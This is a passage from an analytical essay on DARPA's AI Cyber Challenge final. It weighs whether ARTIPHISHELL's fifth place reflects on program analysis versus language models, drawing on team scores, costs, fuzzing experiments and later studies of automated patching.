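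The total was also large enough to pay for many more patches. When Zhang and colleagues ran a small patching agent three times on each of the 63 planted flaws, the model use cost $222, or a little over a dollar per attempt. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of ARTIPHISHELL's three most-used models. At that price, ten attempts at each of ARTIPHISHELL's 28 flaws would have cost about $330. If the budget fault did reduce the number of patches, it more likely did so by cutting off the patchers at the wrong time or giving them too small a share. A cut-off would fit the pattern of the scores, because the fuzzers could have kept finding C flaws after the patchers, which needed a model, had stopped. Crashes in the patching components could have produced the same pattern.

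## Does fifth place count against program analysis?

The evidence best fits the reading that crashes and faults distorted the ranking too much for ARTIPHISHELL's fifth place to count for or against program analysis. The results on individual flaws do, however, show where program analysis and language models are each stronger. At least two other readings of the ranking are possible. Language models may have overtaken program analysis, so that Shellphish's long experience with the older methods was little help, or those methods may have worked well while ARTIPHISHELL lost its points elsewhere.

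Every finalist combined program analysis with language models, so the ranking compares different combinations of the two. The table gives the most relevant figures, which come from Zhang and colleagues.

| System | Final score | PoV points, C | PoV points, Java | Spent on models | Spent on computing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Atlantis | 392.8 | 52.6 | 27.0 | $29,400 | $73,900 |
| Buttercup | 219.4 | 31.0 | 21.3 | $21,100 | $18,500 |
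| RoboDuck (Theori) | 210.7 | 22.7 | 31.6 | $11,500 | $20,300 |
| FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 22.6 | 29.7 | $12,200 | $63,200 |
| ARTIPHISHELL | 135.9 | 31.4 | 16.5 | $2,900 | $54,900 |
| BugBuster | 105.0 | 49.1 | 21.1 | $1,100 | $38,700 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 0.0 | $600 | $7,100 |

### The case for language models

Teams that spent more on models generally scored higher. The only exceptions were RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain, which spent nearly the same amount as each other. Spending on computing showed no such pattern. ARTIPHISHELL spent almost three times as much on it as Buttercup did but scored lower.

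Some of this link probably exists because success increases spending. Each flaw that a system finds gives its patchers more work, and a system that crashes spends less and scores lower. The link also depends heavily on patches, which every finalist wrote with models. It is much weaker for PoVs, where BugBuster came second with 70.1 points despite spending less on models than any system except Lacrosse.

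The final ranking gives some further support to the use of models. About 12 hours before DARPA announced the scores, lkmidas (2025), a member of BugBuster's team, sorted the finalists in *Two-year Recap*. lkmidas put BugBuster and Lacrosse in a group that relied on fuzzing with some help from models, and RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain in a group that relied mainly on models. lkmidas placed ARTIPHISHELL between the groups because Grammar Guy used a model so heavily to help the fuzzers. The two model-led systems came third and fourth, ARTIPHISHELL fifth, and the two fuzzing-led systems sixth and seventh. BugBuster's team had doubted that a model-led design could work, and lkmidas conceded that they were "proven very wrong". However, Buttercup, which lkmidas considered the closest to BugBuster in design, came second.

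A laboratory test gives better evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested which of the 63 planted flaws plain parallel fuzzing could find without a language model. In parallel fuzzing, many copies of a fuzzer run at once and share their inputs. They ran the fuzzers only on harnesses that could reach a planted flaw, gave each harness 16 processor cores and up to six hours, and counted a flaw as found if any of three runs triggered it. Fuzzing found 34 flaws and missed 29. In the contest, the seven systems together found 22 of those 29.

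Fifteen of the 22 were in delta challenges. The code changes that contained planted flaws were between 163 and 1,407 lines long, so a model could read them in full and then work out what input would trigger the flaw. In two curl challenges, the program reached the flawed code through a function pointer, a variable that holds the address of the function to call. Such pointers hide the route to a flaw, but some systems still worked out the route.

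Program analysis has its own method for this kind of task, called directed fuzzing, which favours inputs that bring the program closer to a chosen piece of code, such as lines that have just changed. Atlantis and BugBuster both had a directed fuzzer, but at least one system without directed fuzzing also found every planted flaw that either of them found in the delta challenges.

Models also helped with flaws where the harmful data had to survive decompression, URL decoding or the conversion of Unicode characters to a standard form. Models could get past these steps by writing scripts, as they did when producing seeds.

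Zhang and colleagues did not switch the language models off, so they infer the models' role from the systems' designs. The inference is reasonable because Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain added little to basic fuzzing except language models, and each found several flaws that fuzzing alone had missed. But every system missed two curl flaws that needed a chain of exact calculations, one of which involved AES encryption and Base64 encoding. The models' errors built up from step to step, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that ordinary tools could check the intermediate results.

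### The case for program analysis

In the same laboratory test, plain fuzzing found 30 of the 40 planted flaws in C, but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Java programs often require input in complex formats such as XML, and their default sample inputs were poorer. Many of the Java flaws also made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly.

The result for C partly reflects the organisers' choices. They made most of the flaws in Wireshark, shadowsocks-libev and systemd easy to trigger because they wanted to test patching and the sorting of duplicates there. Those three projects contained 21 of the 40 C flaws, so 75 per cent is not a general success rate for fuzzing.

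Under contest conditions, BugBuster's C PoVs earned 49.1 points, close to the 52.6 that Atlantis earned. According to lkmidas, the team chose methods it already trusted and focused on making them stable. It gave the fuzzers inputs, sorted by file type, that had triggered known vulnerabilities in other projects. A model also wrote scripts that produced new seeds, so BugBuster was not a purely classical system. But the team spent $1,100 on models in total, including their use for patching and SARIF verdicts.

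Theori built RoboDuck on the opposite principle. Theori (2025), in *AI Cyber Challenge and Theori's RoboDuck*, describes a system that can produce a PoV without fuzzing or symbolic execution and keeps the older methods as a backup. It works in stages so that the expensive steps handle few candidates:

- Language models and Infer, a static analyser, list possible flaws. About 99.9 per cent of Infer's warnings were false.
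- A model rates how likely each one is to be real, at a cost of about a tenth of a cent.
- An agent investigates up to a fifth of them, starting with the highest rated, at about 50 cents each.
- Another agent writes inputs for those that still look real, and runs them.

Some of Theori's members had worked on Mayhem, the system that won DARPA's 2016 contest with fuzzing and symbolic execution. They chose language models for their new system partly because it would improve whenever the models did.

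RoboDuck scored the most points for Java PoVs, and FuzzingBrain came second. In C, both scored less than ARTIPHISHELL and less than half as much as BugBuster. RoboDuck's C score is hard to interpret because the system stopped making progress partway through the final, but Zhang and colleagues report no such halt for FuzzingBrain. The contest scores therefore show the same split as the laboratory test, with fuzzing stronger in C and language models stronger in Java. ARTIPHISHELL fits the fuzzing side of that split, since it ranked third on C PoVs and sixth on Java PoVs.

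Even RoboDuck benefited from fuzzers. Its agents gave the fuzzers inputs that had failed to cause a crash, and Theori sometimes saw a fuzzer turn one of these into a crash before the agent could.

Atlantis is the best comparison for ARTIPHISHELL's overall design because large research teams built both systems and both tried many techniques at once. Atlantis won by a wide margin, so using many techniques was not a handicap in itself. Team Atlanta concluded that "traditional program analysis remains essential", but only after extensive work to make it cope with large programs. The team had hoped to use existing tools such as SymCC unmodified, but found that none was ready.

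Atlantis also spent the most on language models, so it is weaker evidence for the older methods than that conclusion suggests. In *From Skeptics to Believers* (OpenSSF, 2026), a podcast interview, Taesoo Kim of Team Atlanta recalls that the team began the contest sceptical of AI tools and changed its mind completely. Symbolic execution also contributed little. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the concolic module produced only 1.7 per cent of Atlantis's results. ARTIPHISHELL probably lost very little by not having such a module.

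### Why the ranking cannot decide

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to reliability. Buttercup made no further progress after the third of the seven phases, and RoboDuck after the fourth. The most likely cause is a Wireshark challenge with 47 harnesses, which took up about 20.9 GB each once compiled. The total of about 1 TB was enough to crash a system that did not manage its disks carefully. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. Even Atlantis failed on every challenge from Apache POI, a Java library for Office documents that contained seven planted flaws.

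BugBuster's sixth place shows how much a single fault could affect a team's rank. BugBuster had 41 correct PoVs, 13 more than ARTIPHISHELL, but it lost most of its patch points to a fault in its submission process, and only three of its patches counted as correct. Four more correct patches, each scoring ARTIPHISHELL's average for a bundled patch, would have put BugBuster ahead of ARTIPHISHELL.

Teams also lost points through small mismatches with the organisers' set-up. One flaw in systemd crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but some systems ran it once, got no crash and discarded a valid PoV. A flaw in dav1d needed a different sanitizer from the usual one. Several teams had included it, but only Buttercup handled the flaw correctly. Neither fuzzing nor a better language model would have solved these problems.

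The laboratory test supports the same conclusion about ARTIPHISHELL. Plain fuzzing found 34 planted flaws, while ARTIPHISHELL, which also had LLM agents, had 28 correct PoVs. Conditions were easier in the test, since the researchers knew which harnesses to use and no other challenges shared the machines. Still, fuzzing, ARTIPHISHELL's simplest method, must have been able to find many of the flaws the system missed. Zhang and colleagues estimate that plain fuzzing and a minimal patching agent could have finished in the top three if they had run reliably throughout the contest.

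The proper way to measure what each technique contributes is an ablation, which removes components one at a time and compares the results. No one has published one for ARTIPHISHELL. Zhang and colleagues considered moving all the teams' techniques onto one platform to measure them, but judged that this would take too many resources. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) compares a successor to FuzzingBrain with six finalists, including ARTIPHISHELL, on the 40 planted C flaws, but its ablation removes components only from that successor.

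An ablation of ARTIPHISHELL would also need care because its methods overlap. If the fuzzers could find 20 flaws by themselves and the agents could also find 20, with 15 in common, the whole system would find 25. Removing either method would leave 20, so each would seem to add only five. A fair test would have to remove each method, run each one alone, and count the inputs that fuzzers and agents pass to each other.

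### The released code

All seven teams published their systems, so other researchers could in principle run such tests, but doing so is difficult. Chin and colleagues, most of whom work at Georgia Tech, the winning team's base, examined the released code and found the systems "largely unusable" outside the teams that built them. The systems had relied on cloud services that the organisers shut down after the contest. Shellphish has since published a guide to running ARTIPHISHELL locally, which the Atlantis release lacked. But researchers cannot take a component out of any of the seven systems and use it elsewhere, so nobody can easily test Grammar Guy with another team's fuzzer.

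OSS-CRS is a platform meant to solve this problem by letting components from different systems run side by side, exchange inputs and patches, and work within fixed budgets. Chin and colleagues moved three bug-finding parts of Atlantis onto it and ran them on eight open-source projects. They found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them severe, using one machine and up to 24 hours and $50 of model credit per project. They dropped the concolic engines, which caused trouble on many projects.

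Other finalists have kept finding bugs too. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that FuzzingBrain has found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, and maintainers have confirmed 43 of them. Team Atlanta has found 25 with OSS-CRS, and BugBuster's team has found 22. Woeste gives no such figure for ARTIPHISHELL. These counts show that the systems are useful outside the contest, but not which techniques found the bugs. FuzzingBrain, which relied mainly on models in 2025, still uses fuzzing.

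### What newer models can do

Patching has moved furthest towards general tools. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compares Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, with rebuilt versions of three designs that the finalists had used, on 19 Java flaws from AIxCC. One design followed a fixed sequence of steps, including static analysis to find the relevant code. Another used a single agent, and the third used several. Claude Code repaired 16 flaws, and the best specialised design repaired 13. Claude Code used far more tokens, so it cost more.

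Newer models have also improved the results. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tests ten combinations of agent and model on all 63 planted flaws. Each agent received the source code, the crash report and an input that caused the crash, with no special instructions. The best combinations repaired about 45 flaws correctly, compared with 33 for Claude Code with a 2025 model in the earlier study by Zhang and colleagues. The choice of model affected the results more than the choice of agent did.

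These results weaken the case for elaborate patching systems such as ARTIPHISHELL's, which ranks root causes and uses two patchers. They don't remove the need for program analysis, because the researchers supplied the crashing input in both tests, and a real search has to find that input first. The agents also depended on a compiler, a test suite and a replay of the crash to reject bad patches.

About 20 per cent of even the best agent's patches passed all of those checks and were still wrong. Team Atlanta examined 145 such patches by hand and found that the most common fault was a change to the program's normal behaviour. Others stopped the crash without repairing its cause, for example by enlarging a buffer when the mistake was in calculating its size. Xu and colleagues counted a patch as correct if it stopped the crash and passed the project's tests, so some of Claude Code's 16 repairs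 may be wrong in the same way.

The evidence on finding bugs is less direct. Zhang and colleagues mention the striking results of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in 2026. Anthropic later had 45 agents look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects, according to a summary by PentesterLab (2026). Agents that could share tools and choose their own targets found many flaws that agents with assigned areas missed, and the two groups' findings overlapped little. Strong models evidently still miss flaws that another search strategy can find. But the experiment compared ways of organising agents, so it doesn't show how much a fuzzer would add.

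Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to make simpler systems possible. They also think models will still hallucinate and give different answers to the same question, so systems will still need methods that don't depend on a model. On that view, ARTIPHISHELL's 53 components may be more than a system now needs, but fuzzers, sanitizers and tests remain useful because they can show that a model's answer is wrong.

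### What Shellphish's members say

Members of Shellphish have made similar comments about their own agents. Team Atlanta recalls Yan Shoshitaishvili saying in an interview that Shellphish had to babysit its language models. Shellphish also built an agent to watch for changes in the models' performance, since a provider's update could make a working component worse.

Wil Gibbs, who co-led the team, worries most about errors that look convincing. He told Arizona State University that a reader who isn't paying close attention will think a model's answer is correct "up until the point that you have a problem". Gibbs and several teammates have since founded a company, also called Artiphishell, and raised about $1.5 million.

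The company Artiphishell builds on its customers' existing bug-finding tools instead of replacing them. Firms often run static analysers to meet security rules, and these can produce thousands of warnings, most of them unimportant. Artiphishell's product checks whether an attacker could reach the code behind each warning, then tries to reproduce the flaw. It writes a patch if it succeeds and lowers the warning's priority if it fails.

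Gibbs says that in a test of 1,000 warnings, the product reproduced about 50 real vulnerabilities. Some of the other 950 warnings may also have been real, since failing to reproduce a vulnerability does not prove that the warning is false. But the company gives its customers a result they can reproduce themselves, whereas ARTIPHISHELL relied on a language model's judgment of such warnings in the final.
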